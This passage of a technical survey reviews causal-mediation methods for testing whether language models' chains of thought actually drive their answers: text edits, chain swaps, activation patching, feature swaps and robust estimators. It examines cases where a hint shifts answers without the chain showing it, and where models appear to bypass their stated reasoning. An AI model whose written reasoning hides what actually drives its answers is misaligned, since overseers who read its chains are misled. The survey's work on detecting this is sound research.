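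The other experiment tested the role of attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each earlier token when it processes a new one. The researchers recorded patterns from unedited runs on 20 other sums and imposed them on the edited chains. The model then gave the altered result 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% with patterns from edited runs. So an edit seems to shift the model's attention away from the altered number. Subtracting a direction associated with doubt from the activations had a similar effect, raising the rate from 21.1% to 56.6%, although the researchers found no strong sign that edits normally move activations along that direction.

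They conclude that the test changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. A step may contribute to the answer in an ordinary run but stop contributing once a researcher alters it.

### A simpler account of the same results

In each chain the number 511 appears twice, first as the result of one sum and then as the start of the next. A supplementary experiment by Kang and colleagues altered the copies separately and together:

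- altering only the first copy produced the altered result 9.4% of the time;
- altering only the second produced it 21.1% of the time;
- altering both produced it every time.

The same was true of the final total. Altering only its last copy never changed the answer given to the user, but altering its last two copies changed the answer in 99.2% of cases.

These results suggest that the model uses a number when its copies agree and relies on another source when they don't. This one fixed rule could explain most of the findings. The copies always agree in an unedited chain, so researchers can only see what the model does when they disagree by editing it. The attention results also fit, since a model would use attention to compare the copies and draw on another source. If so, the edit does change which information the model uses, as Kang and colleagues say, but only because the researchers introduced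 a contradiction, which a consistent edit avoids.

Because of this distinction, the 39.3% does not imply that the remaining 60.7% of steps are after-the-fact justification. With both copies altered, the model followed the chain every time at the second sum, even though the question still implied a different number. This shows that the text can determine the next number, an effect that mostly did not appear when only one copy was edited. It does not establish that the model relies on 511 in ordinary runs, where the chain and a direct calculation lead to the same result.

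Kang and colleagues read the cases of disagreement as evidence that the model calculates from the original numbers in the question. To estimate how often this happens, they add the success rates of separate edits and attribute the remainder to the question. But these rates are not additive. Altering one copy succeeds 9.4% of the time and altering the other succeeds 21.1% of the time, a sum of 30.5%, while altering both succeeds 100% of the time.

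The layer experiment has a similar problem. The replacement activation came from a run on another sum in which 611 was the correct number. By layer 5, that activation may already have contained information from the earlier copy of 611 in that run's chain. Inserting it could therefore have the same effect as altering both copies, in which case the layer window would not show where a check takes place.

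Imposing attention patterns also disrupts the model's computation. At the first sum, patterns from edited runs often produced numbers that matched neither the original nor the altered result. When the model had to copy the total, both kinds of imposed pattern lowered the rate of altered answers. With other prompts, and with a small version of DeepSeek-R1, most steps either almost always followed the edit or almost never did, so the mixed average applies to only one prompt and one model.

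For the Hohokam question, an edit that alters a claim should also change everything that depends on it. A chain that the model wrote under the hint is likely to repeat the claim about temple mounds and draw a conclusion from it, and swapping the whole chain keeps the two consistent. Editing one sentence may leave others that contradict it. The small number changes in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* can create the same kind of contradiction wherever an unaltered copy of the number remains.

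### Edits with a known right response

When a researcher edits free text, it is often unclear what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this with its fixed rule for deriving the decision from an intermediate structure. It tested 12 models on four benchmarks:

- RiceChem, where the grade for a chemistry answer is the number of rubric items marked true;
- AVeriTeC, where answers to yes-or-no questions determine whether a claim is supported;
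- TabFact, where a query on a table decides whether a statement holds;
- CRUXEval, where a record of a program's variables leads to its output.

In one run, Qwen-3 8B marked seven rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers switched one item to false, the model gave a grade of 6.

The study reports how often a model's decision matches its own structure, and how often it matches both before and after an edit. On AVeriTeC, the averages were about 0.72 and 0.49. Part of this drop is automatic, because the second score adds a requirement and can never exceed the first. A fairer comparison uses consistency after the edit alone. The table shows the published scores averaged over all 12 models. The AVeriTeC figures are slightly lower than those the study quotes, which match the average when the largest model is left out.

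| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent after the edit | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Editing reduced consistency by 0.15 on AVeriTeC but increased it on TabFact. The clearest evidence that some models bypass the structure comes from CRUXEval, where the largest model, Qwen3-235B, was consistent in 74% of cases before the edit and 17% after it. A model that is good at reading code can work out a program's output directly, so it has little need for the structure.

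Models followed edits that introduced an error into a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. If models resist text that conflicts with the question, we would expect the opposite, because a correction removes a conflict. But the two kinds of edit were tested on different questions, since the researchers made corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those questions were probably harder. Researchers could test both kinds of edit on the same questions by sampling several structures for each question until some were right and some wrong.

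In another experiment, the model passed its structure to a program that applied the rule. The gap between the two scores nearly disappeared for most models, and on AVeriTeC it was at most 0.03. The paper concludes that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule. This fits one of its printed examples, in which Qwen-3 8B marked four rubric items true but gave a grade of 6. However, the program also changes the task, because the model only has to copy its structure into a request and the program makes the decision. This is a good way to ensure that an edited checklist controls the outcome, but it doesn't explain why a model departed from the checklist when it applied the rule itself.

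The researchers also told models that the structure might have been edited and should take priority. On AVeriTeC, the strongest version of this instruction raised the share of cases that were consistent both times from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen-3 8B. The instruction did not make the rule easier to apply, so many of the larger model's failures seem to reflect how it resolves a conflict between the checklist and the evidence.

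Training on pairs of responses, with the one that followed the edit marked as better, raised Qwen-3 8B's score on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.73. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92, but its score after edits stayed about the same, at 0.29. Both results describe the retrained model and are not evidence of how the original model used its reasoning.

### Errors early and late in the chain

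An edit's effect may also depend on its position. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured the loss of confidence in the correct answer. Their measure of confidence is a margin, the model's score for the correct answer token minus its score for the best alternative, scaled so that models are comparable. The effect of the change is

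100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

For a model that initially favours the correct answer, a value of 100 means the margin has vanished, and a negative value means it has grown.

Ye and colleagues tested three models on 100 problems from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the average effect was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, which contains logic problems about invented creatures, the average effects were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order. Gemma answered 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly, and corrupting its chains made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that the chain distracts Gemma from an answer it has already computed.

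They call the step with the largest average effect the *reasoning horizon* and place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, with later steps having little or negative influence. Their results for individual models and tasks vary more. For DeepSeek on GSM8K, the largest effect came at step 5 of 8 (63%). On PrOntoQA, it came at the last of 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek, so there was no later decline.

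Deleting the later steps makes all these values hard to interpret. Suppose the margin is 10 after the full chain, 5 when the chain stops after a correct step, and 4 when it stops after a corrupted version of that step. The reported effect is 60, but 50 comes from the deletion and only 10 from the error. Gemma's negative value could also come from the deletion, if the deleted steps had been lowering its confidence. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect may mean only that the earlier steps were already sufficient. Stopping the chain at the same point without an error would separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the error.

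They also filtered the edits by *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, averaged over its tokens. On GSM8K, the edited text's perplexity could be at most 1.5 times the original's. Because perplexity is an average, an edit containing a very unlikely number can still pass this filter. If one token in a 200-token text becomes a thousand times less likely, the perplexity rises by only about 3.5%.

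### Checks for a swap experiment

Researchers can check how plausible a pasted chain is under the prompt that receives it by comparing its probability with those of chains the model writes under that prompt. One pass over the text gives the probability of every token. They should look at the least likely tokens as well as the total, and estimate the effects separately for likely and unlikely chains. Suppose the natural direct effect is 0.05 among swaps where the pasted chain is about as likely as the model's own, and 0.35 among swaps where it is least likely. The model may be giving less weight to the unlikely chains. But the same pattern could appear if the hint has its strongest direct effect on the questions where it changes the chain most, so the pattern is a warning sign, not proof. Dropping the unlikely swaps would bias the average towards questions on which the hint has little effect.

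Researchers can run a placebo swap by sampling two chains from the same prompt and pasting one in place of the other. Individual answers will change, but the average should not. If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.85 in ordinary hinted runs and 0.78 after the placebo swap, the procedure itself lowers the probability by 0.07. Stray formatting is a likely cause. An average close to 0.85 would rule out large errors of this kind. It would not rule out that the model discounts chains that don't fit the prompt, because the placebo chains do fit. When testing single steps, researchers can instead replace a step with one from another run that makes the same claim.

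To paraphrase the chain, the model rewrites it in different words but keeps every claim, number and conclusion. If swapping in an unhinted chain lowers the probability of the hinted answer by 0.30 and a paraphrase of the original lowers it by 0.25, most of the apparent effect may come from changes in wording. The model that wrote the chain should also write the paraphrase, given what Wang and colleagues found about text reworded by another model, and a person should check that the claims survived. Even a faithful paraphrase may remove a real influence, since a hint can act through emphasis or a confident tone.

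One check compares errors that researchers insert with errors that the model makes by itself. When the model answers the temple-mound question repeatedly without a hint, its reasoning will sometimes include the false claim about the Hohokam. Researchers can insert the same claim at a similar point in chains that lack it, then compare how often each version leads to the answer Hohokam. If the model follows its own error 80% of the time and the inserted one 20%, the edit probably understates the claim's effect, but the natural chains could instead contain other mistakes that favour the same answer. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by revising the rest of the edited chain to agree with the claim. If the rate then rises from 20% to nearly 80%, contradictions within the edited chain could account for most of the difference, as they seem to have done when Kang and colleagues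 altered only one copy of a number.

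## Taking internal activations as the mediator

A chain of thought can influence the answer only through the activations that the model computes while reading it, so researchers can intervene on those activations without changing the text. The standard technique, *activation patching*, replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Suppose the model answers the temple-mound question without a chain of thought, and the mediator M is the output of layer 15 at one token.

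1. Run the model without the hint, store the activation and read the probability of the hinted answer. This is θ(0,0).
2. Do the same with the hint to get θ(1,1).
3. Run the unhinted prompt again, but insert the hinted activation when the model reaches layer 15. The later layers continue from there, and the output is θ(0,1).
4. Insert the unhinted activation into the hinted run to get θ(1,0).

Studies often refer to these runs as clean, corrupted and patched. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, call a run clean if the model has the correct inputs and corrupted if they have altered one of them. They insert clean activations into the corrupted run and report

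lift = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the corrupted prompt is version 0 and the clean prompt is version 1, the lift equals [θ(0,1) − θ(0,0)] / [θ(1,1) − θ(0,0)], the pure indirect effect as a share of the total effect. With the cells from the first worked example (0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.85), it is 40%. Inserting the corrupted activation into the clean run gives the natural indirect effect, which is 73% of the total. A study that patches in only one direction measures only one of these effects and cannot detect the interaction between the prompt and the activation.

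Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one neuron (a single number in an activation) or one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to its value from the "man" prompt. They called the resulting change in the ratio the natural indirect effect, but it is the pure indirect effect, expressed as a proportion of the original ratio.

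### What changes inside the network

For a given text, a model computes the same activations every time, apart from small rounding differences. M(0) and M(1) are therefore single values for each question, so the four cells need no sampling, and the cross-world assumption holds automatically. However, an activation from one prompt will almost never occur under the other, so a patch may put later layers in a state they would never reach in an ordinary run.

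Activations also form a sequence, because each layer reads the output of the one before. Suppose the hint influences the answer only through one position at layers 15, 16 and 17. Patching that position at any one of these layers transfers the whole effect. The three results add up to 300% because they all measure the same path. Replacing the activations at every position in one layer also transfers the whole effect, whatever the model is doing, because the later layers have no other input, so an indirect effect of 100% in that case is useful only for checking the patching code.

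Even within one layer, the separate effects of units can sum to something different from their joint effect. Vig and colleagues compared the sum of the neurons' separate effects with the effect of changing all the neurons at once. Across five sizes of GPT-2, the sums ranged from 2.1 to 6.8, while the joint effects ranged from 97 to 225. They concluded that neurons amplify one another. For attention heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

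Part of the gap between the neurons' summed and joint effects may come from measuring effects on a ratio. If 100 neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.05, each has an effect of 0.05 and the effects sum to 5. Together they multiply the ratio by about 131.5, an effect of 130.5, even though no neuron changes another's multiplier. For comparison, the smallest GPT-2 had a sum of 6.8 and a joint effect of 130.9. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held under other measures, including a logarithmic one, so the scale may not explain the whole gap. Effects on log-odds would still be easier to add up than effects on a ratio.

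Redundancy causes a different problem, which changing the scale cannot fix. Suppose the hint switches on two units, either of which alone can raise the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.85. The table shows the probability after each patch.

| Units patched | Unhinted values into the hinted run | Hinted values into the unhinted run |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.85 (no change) | 0.85 (+0.75) |
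| Second only | 0.85 (no change) | 0.85 (+0.75) |
| Both | 0.10 (−0.75) | 0.85 (+0.75) |

When the researcher removes the hint's influence from one unit at a time in the hinted run, neither unit appears to matter, yet removing it from both eliminates the whole effect. When the researcher instead adds the hint's influence to one unit at a time in the unhinted run, each unit appears to produce the whole effect, and the separate effects sum to twice the total. If the model needed both units, patching one unit would do nothing in the unhinted run and would remove the whole effect in the hinted run.

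Testing every pair would catch this, but a layer of 4,096 units has about 8.4 million pairs. Vig and colleagues instead built groups of attention heads one head at a time, always adding the head that increased the effect most. In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144. A search that adds units one at a time in the hinted run would still fail in the two-unit example, because neither unit has any effect on its own.

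Later layers can also compensate for a patch. Suppose the second unit is normally off and switches on only when the first is missing. Patching the first unit then leaves the probability at 0.85, and records of ordinary runs don't show that the second unit matters. Holding the second unit off while patching the first would lower the probability to 0.10 and show what the first normally contributes. Chen, Plaat and van Stein mention such *backup circuits* in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* as one reason it is hard to attribute a model's answer to particular components.

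### Patching the chain's activations instead of swapping its text

When a researcher swaps a chain into another prompt, the model computes new activations that depend on the prompt as well as on the chain's words. In the silent Hohokam chain, the activations over "maize and squash" may contain information about the professor's remark, which the model can use when it answers. A text swap doesn't block this influence, so it is counted as part of the direct effect. Patching the activations over the chain replaces both the information from the words and any information from the prompt at those positions.

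| Route from the hint to the answer | Swapping the text | Patching the chain's activations at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Through the chain's words | Indirect | Indirect |
| Through prompt information held in the chain's activations | Direct | Indirect |
| From the prompt to the answer without using the chain's positions | Direct | Direct |

A large effect from patching is therefore weaker evidence that the model relies on the chain's content. To isolate the middle route, a researcher could place the same chain under both prompts and patch only the activations over it. Because the text is identical, any effect would have to come from information about the prompt carried in those activations. Using the same text also keeps the positions aligned, whereas there is no obvious way to match tokens between chains of different lengths.

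Most studies patch one layer at a time, so information from the chain can still reach the answer through other layers. If attention has already moved information from the chain to the answer position at layer 10, patching the chain's positions at layer 20 does not change that information.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, a paper for an ICLR workshop, tried to separate the effect of the chain from the general disruption that patching causes. They ran each question with a chain and without one, then patched activations from the second run into the first. D_chain is the fall in the log-probability of the reference answer when they patched the chain's positions. D_control is the average fall when they patched the same number of random positions elsewhere. They counted any rise as zero. At each layer, the CoT Mediation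 Index is

CMI = (D_chain − D_control) / (D_chain + D_control),

or zero if the result is negative or both falls are tiny. They define *bypass* as 1 − CMI.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over layers was 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. In most models, only a few layers had an index above zero. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning matters more than size. They acknowledge that a low index need not mean that the model bypassed its chain of thought, since the information may have moved to other positions in earlier layers.

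The bypass score is also not a direct effect, because the formula can make it high even when the chain has a large influence. If patching the chain lowers the log-probability by 2 and the control patches lower it by 1, the index is 0.33 and the bypass score is 0.67, even though patching the chain had twice the effect of the control patches. If both kinds of patch lower it by 3, the index is zero.

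D_control can also understate the disruption that patching causes, which would make the index too high. Both prompts begin with the same question, and in these models the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations over the question are the same in both runs. A control patch over the question therefore changes nothing.

Other features of the design could make the index too low. The prompt without a chain consists of the question, the words "Final answer" and the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues matched tokens by position, so the start of the chain received activations computed over those closing words, and these activations may contain the answer. If such a patch raised the answer's probability, they recorded no effect.

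The models did not write the chains either. The StrategyQA chains came from the dataset's own facts and evidence, and the GSM8K chains came from supplied solutions. For ten TruthfulQA questions, the prompt contained no reasoning beyond the instruction "Let's think step by step," so there was no chain to bypass. The index was close to zero on those questions, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe as near-total bypass. On 20 GSM8K problems, the index for DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, ranged from 0 to 0.868. That range may reflect real differences between problems, but this design cannot establish whether a model's own reasoning mediates its answers.

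### Swapping features instead of whole activations

Chen and colleagues patched smaller parts of an activation. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. They tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B (70 million and 2.8 billion parameters) on GSM8K. One prompt contained three worked examples with step-by-step solutions, and the other contained only the problem. They patched between 1 and 256 features from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

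The swaps usually raised the larger model's confidence in the correct answer. In the smaller model, they had inconsistent effects and often lowered it. Swapping randomly chosen features in the larger model often raised confidence more than swapping the features that differed most between the runs, and in one example confidence rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

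With the larger dictionary, which would have 20,480 features for this model, swapping only two features raised the log-probability by more than 3.2, or multiplied the probability by about 25 if the logs are natural. Most randomly chosen features in a sparse dictionary would be inactive in both runs, so swapping them should do very little. Some of the gain might instead come from passing the activation through the autoencoder, which rebuilds it imperfectly. Passing it through without swapping any features would show how much.

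Chen and colleagues also trained a separate autoencoder for each prompt type, so the same entry in the two dictionaries need not represent the same concept. They took activations from layer 2 at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything, so there was no generated chain to act as a mediator. The experiment therefore tests whether some effect of the worked examples can be transferred to another prompt.

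Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, avoided the mismatch by using one autoencoder for both runs. Five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions directly and then after writing a chain of thought. The researchers removed the features that were active in both cases and measured the fall in the answer's probability. The fall was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, and removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The degree of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the fall. A case with above-median overlap had a 54% chance of an above-median fall.

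These results are good evidence that the shared features matter for the answer, but they do not establish that the chain produced those features, since the same features were active when the model answered without one. Estimating an indirect effect would require setting the features to the values that another prompt produces, rather than removing them.

### When the answer becomes settled

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Worked examples led the models to write chains in a fixed form, with B = 5 first, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover numbers from activations. In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probes for problems of this form recovered A in only 18% to 26% of cases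 before the chain and in 93% to 100% during it.

Kudo and colleagues then patched activations in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing those over one equation, four layers at a time, with activations from a different problem. A patch succeeded if the model gave the other problem's answer. Patches over the chain often succeeded, mainly in the equations just before the answer, while patches over the original problem had little effect. They conclude that the chain faithfully reflects how the model computes the answer.

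The chain's text stayed fixed during these patches, so a patch to the original problem could affect the answer only directly, without changing the words of the chain. In this sense, the direct effect was small. But the test could miss some direct effects. Suppose the model is solving A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3, and the activations come from A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, whose answer is 7. If the model worked directly from the problem, patching only the equation for B would give 2 + 6 = 8, and patching only the equation for A would give 1 + 4 = 5. Both patches would count as failures because neither gives 7. Getting 7 requires patching both equations together, so testing them one at a time would miss the effect.

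Patching could still have transferred a complete answer stored at one place in the prompt, so the result does count against an answer settled in advance. The test on the intermediate value B also avoids the problem, because B depends on a single equation. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching that equation in the original problem almost never changed the value of B that the model wrote in its chain. In models from other families, it had a weak effect.

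These findings seem to conflict with *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, which reports that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing a chain. But the tasks and interventions differ. Kudo and colleagues point out that earlier work by Cox found this on questions a model could answer from factual knowledge, while the probe struggled on a logical-deduction task where the model had to work out the answer. Cox and colleagues also let the model write a new chain after changing its activations, so the change could affect the answer through the text, whereas Kudo and colleagues kept the text fixed.

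### Recovering an answer from a single activation

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) took the activation at one token of a chain of thought and patched it into the end of a prompt that asked for only the answer. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of GSM8K problems under that prompt. For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led it to the correct answer.

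That figure depends heavily on how many patches they tried. With about 179 tokens per chain and 17 layers, each problem had roughly 3,000 patches. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 0.2% per patch would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The average success rates are more informative, at about 20% in early layers and 30% in later ones, well above 8.7%. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the activations behind successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked, so disturbing the model was sometimes enough to produce a success.

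A patch could also succeed without containing the solution, by causing the model to start reasoning. When a patch led the model to write out full reasoning, the answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the model gave only a final answer. Many patches may therefore have worked this way, which would make the new text a second mediator between the patch and the answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the test to 25 tasks. On average, 17% of the chain activations in Llama and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B recovered the answer. They then built a direction for each question from its successful and failed patches and turned the model's activation to point in that direction, which raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%. But identifying the successful patches required knowing the correct answers.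 A direction averaged over a whole task left accuracy at 46%, so this selection may account for much of the gain.

### Swapping states in a model that reasons without text

Liang and Pan studied a model trained to reason in six internal vectors instead of words. Each problem starts with a number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate value is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 13 × 2 + 1 = 27. Liang and Pan paired problems with the same last input but different intermediate values, and swapped activations between them one position at a time. If the model used the intermediate value at that position, the swap should make it give the other problem's answer.

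A separate test stopped the answer position from reading all but one of the reasoning positions. Blocking all of them reduced accuracy from 100% to 3.8%.

| Position | Switched to the other problem's answer after a swap | Accuracy when the answer could read only this reasoning position |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| First vector | 80.1% | 87% |
| Second vector | 71.5% | 97% |
| Fifth vector | 0.5% | 47% |
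| Sixth vector | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

The start marker has the largest effect in the swap test, but it is almost useless as the only source. It seems to act by shaping the vectors that follow, which the answer position then reads. Despite the fall from 90.1% to zero in the swap test, the later vectors contain information the model can use, and the fifth alone can support nearly half of the correct answers. When researchers swap only the fifth vector, the first four still contain the original value, so the change may not affect the answer. This is the two-unit problem in a real network. Liang and Pan's probes could read the intermediate value at all six vectors, and their conclusion that the early and middle vectors are the main route fits both tests.

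The step-by-step pattern also held only for short problems. With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could usually recover only the last one or two intermediate values. When they replaced 50 with a prime such as 41, accuracy fell sharply, and on longer problems the late intermediate value disappeared from the vectors too.

### Conflicting results and small models

In arithmetic, activations at the reasoning positions clearly can affect the answer, but the studies disagree about which positions matter most. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded most often (33.6%, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter), while Kudo and colleagues found that the last equations mattered most. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how much text the model could write after the patch. Kudo and colleagues read one token, so the patched activation had to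 supply nearly everything needed for the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed up to 400 tokens, enough for the model to start a new solution from an early activation. When they allowed fewer than 25 tokens, patches from the last quarter succeeded most often.

The near-zero CMI scores are harder to reconcile with the other results, but they are only weak evidence that models bypass their chains of thought because of how the index works. Mehrafarin and colleagues and Wang, Wang and colleagues both found larger effects in middle and late layers. But in the three-digit sums that Kang and colleagues studied, replacing activations in the last layers mostly left the original number in place. The best layers to patch probably depend on which token is patched and where the activation comes from.

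All of these models are small compared with the frontier models of 2026. Liang and Pan's main model has three layers and learned only this kind of task. The contrast between the two Pythia models shows how much a result can change with size, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Outside researchers cannot patch the leading closed models because they have no access to the activations.

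Larger models may work out more of an answer before writing anything. In tests by Kudo and colleagues, the best probe before the chain of thought recovered the intermediate value B 50.5% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, but recovered the final answer only about 18% of the time in both. A stronger model might compute both values in advance on a problem this easy. To compare models fairly, researchers would need to make the sums harder until each model could no longer answer without a chain, then run the same patches on problems easier and harder than that point.

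## Estimating the effects from recorded runs with cross-fitting

The swap experiment requires someone to place a chain under a prompt that did not produce it. Sometimes nobody can do that, and researchers have only a record of ordinary runs, each with a question W, a prompt version A, a mediator M and an outcome Y. This can happen for several reasons:

- An outside researcher may have logs of past runs but no access to the model.
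- The provider's interface may not let users supply the reasoning that comes before an answer.
- The mediator may be a feature that people or an AI judge code from the chain, such as how confident it sounds. Nobody can change the confidence of a text without changing its words, and the new words may have effects of their own.
- Reruns may cost too much, for example when an agent works for hours and experts then grade the result.

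If researchers assigned the prompt versions at random, they can estimate θ(1,1) and θ(0,0) with simple averages of the recorded outcomes. For θ(1,0), the hinted prompt with an unhinted chain, they need the mediation formula, and they must estimate the quantities in it without letting errors in those estimates make the result unreliable.

### What a researcher can know without estimating it

An analyst of human data usually has to estimate the probability of each treatment, the expected outcome for each treatment and mediator value, and the distribution of the mediator. These are called *nuisance functions* because they are needed to estimate the effect but are not of interest themselves. A researcher who can run the language model can often find all three directly.

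The prompt probability is known by design. If every question appears equally often with and without the hint, it is 1/2. A swap gives the expected outcome for any prompt and chain. The model's token probabilities also give the *density ratio*, which is how much likelier a chain m is without the hint than with it:

f(m|0,W) / f(m|1,W) = exp[log-probability of m without the hint − log-probability of m with it].

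These have to be the probabilities that the sampler actually used, including the effect of temperature and of any rule that discards unlikely tokens.

Anyone who can score a recorded chain under the other prompt can usually also read the answer's probability under that prompt, which amounts to performing the swap. The exact ratio is therefore most useful when chains are easy to score but outcomes are hard to obtain, as with the agent whose work experts grade. The exact ratio also applies to whole chains, so for a coded feature such as a claim about temple mounds, the researcher would have to add up the probabilities of every chain containing the claim. In practice, the ratio for such a feature has to be estimated.

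### A formula that corrects its own predictions

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, derived a formula that gives each run a score. The average score estimates θ(1,0):

score = [1{A=1} / p(1|W)] · [f(M|0,W) / f(M|1,W)] · (Y − μ(1,M,W))
  + [1{A=0} / p(0|W)] · (μ(1,M,W) − ω(W))
  + ω(W).

Here 1{A=1} is 1 for a hinted run and 0 otherwise, and p(a|W) is the probability of prompt version a for that question. The outcome regression μ(1,M,W) predicts the outcome when the prompt contains the hint and the mediator is M. ω(W) = E[μ(1,M,W) | A=0, W] is the average of that prediction over mediator values from unhinted runs.

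The formula is easiest to read from the bottom. ω(W) is the predicted probability, for the question as a whole, that the model gives the hinted answer if it sees the hint but has an unhinted chain. Averaging ω(W) over the questions gives the *plug-in* estimate, whose accuracy depends on how accurate the fitted functions are.

The middle line uses the unhinted runs to correct ω. Each of these runs contains a chain the model wrote without the hint, and μ predicts the answer that would follow that chain if the hint were in the prompt. If these predictions average 0.35 on questions for which ω gives 0.30, the line raises the estimate by 0.05.

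The top line corrects μ using the prediction error Y − μ from each hinted run, because only those runs record how the model answers when it sees the hint. Hinted chains are distributed differently from unhinted chains, so the density ratio reweights them to resemble unhinted ones. A chain that is four times as likely without the hint as with it gets a ratio of 4. A chain that openly defers to the professor gets a ratio near zero, because the model would almost never write it without the hint.

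If all the fitted functions are correct, both corrections average to zero. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser proved that the estimate also converges to the right value if any two of the three models (for the outcome, the mediator and the prompt) are correct, a property they call multiple robustness. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (Zhou, 2020) explains why. If only the outcome regression is wrong, its predictions cancel across the three lines, leaving a weighted average of recorded outcomes. If only the mediator model is wrong, the errors Y − μ still average to zero under any weights, leaving the predictions of μ averaged over real unhinted chains.

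When the prompt probability is known, only one of the other two models has to be correct. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser simulated 1,000 datasets of 600 observations each and left an interaction out of the outcome model. Two estimators of the direct effect that relied on that model were off by 0.50 on average, while the multiply robust estimator was off by 0.004.

### Replacing the mediator's density with a classifier

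Estimating a mediator's density can be difficult even when the mediator is a single number. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser reanalysed a randomised trial of job-search workshops for 1,801 unemployed people, with confidence in job searching as the mediator. The estimated direct effect on depressive symptoms was −0.031 with two estimators, but +0.028 with a third that weighted people by the mediator's full density. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser suggest that confidence scores did not follow the bell curve that their density model assumed.

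The density of a page of text is far harder to estimate. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators*, by Abécassis, Zenati and colleagues (2025), notes that without assumptions about a density's shape, the number of observations needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Farbmacher, Huber and colleagues (2020), in *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning*, avoid the density by turning the prediction around. Let e(M,W) be the probability that a run with this question and this mediator came from the hinted prompt. By Bayes' rule,

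f(M|1,W) = e(M,W) · f(M|W) / p(1|W)

f(M|0,W) = [1 − e(M,W)] · f(M|W) / p(0|W).

Dividing the second line by the first cancels f(M|W), the density of the mediator over both prompt versions:

f(M|0,W) / f(M|1,W) = [1 − e(M,W)] / e(M,W) · p(1|W) / p(0|W).

The weight on the top line of the score then becomes

1{A=1} · [1 − e(M,W)] / [e(M,W) · p(0|W)].

The researcher trains a classifier that reads a question and a chain and estimates the probability that the prompt contained the hint. This avoids having to model every chain the language model could write. To estimate the function ω, the researcher uses μ to predict an outcome for each unhinted run, then fits a second regression that predicts those values from the question alone.

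The classifier has to give accurate probabilities, which is harder than guessing the right prompt. Suppose a chain has a 90% chance of coming from the hinted prompt and the classifier gives 95%. Either probability leads to the same guess, but the odds (1 − e)/e fall from 0.111 to 0.053, so the chain gets less than half its proper weight.

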